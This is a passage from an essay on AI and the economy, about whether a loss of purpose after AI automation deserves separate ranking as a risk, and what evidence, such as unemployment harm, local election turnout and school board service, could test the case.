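The rule requires a judgement about what counts as severe, but not an estimate of the chance of a permanent loss, which would be the least reliable number of all. Someone who thinks contented people can suffer a severe loss will rank loss of purpose separately sooner than someone who doesn't. People who disagree about this should say so, instead of leaving the disagreement unstated in their probability estimates.

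A government can use more than one of these approaches. It could help laid-off translators now while watching for signs that people are losing interest in running their own institutions. Turnout at local elections and the number of people willing to serve on a school board would be cheap to track, though either could fall for other reasons.

The evidence so far doesn't meet the first condition. Unemployment can do severe harm, but nobody has shown that a tenth of humanity would suffer such harm in a rich society where people kept control. The second condition is plausible but untested, because no study has followed people who lost their purpose to see whether they became worse at overseeing AI. If AI took over most work in several places and incomes there held up, researchers could test the first condition. The case for ranking the risk separately would be strong if the share of people there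 with a severe and lasting loss of purpose rose above a tenth and was no lower among those who had grown up with AI.
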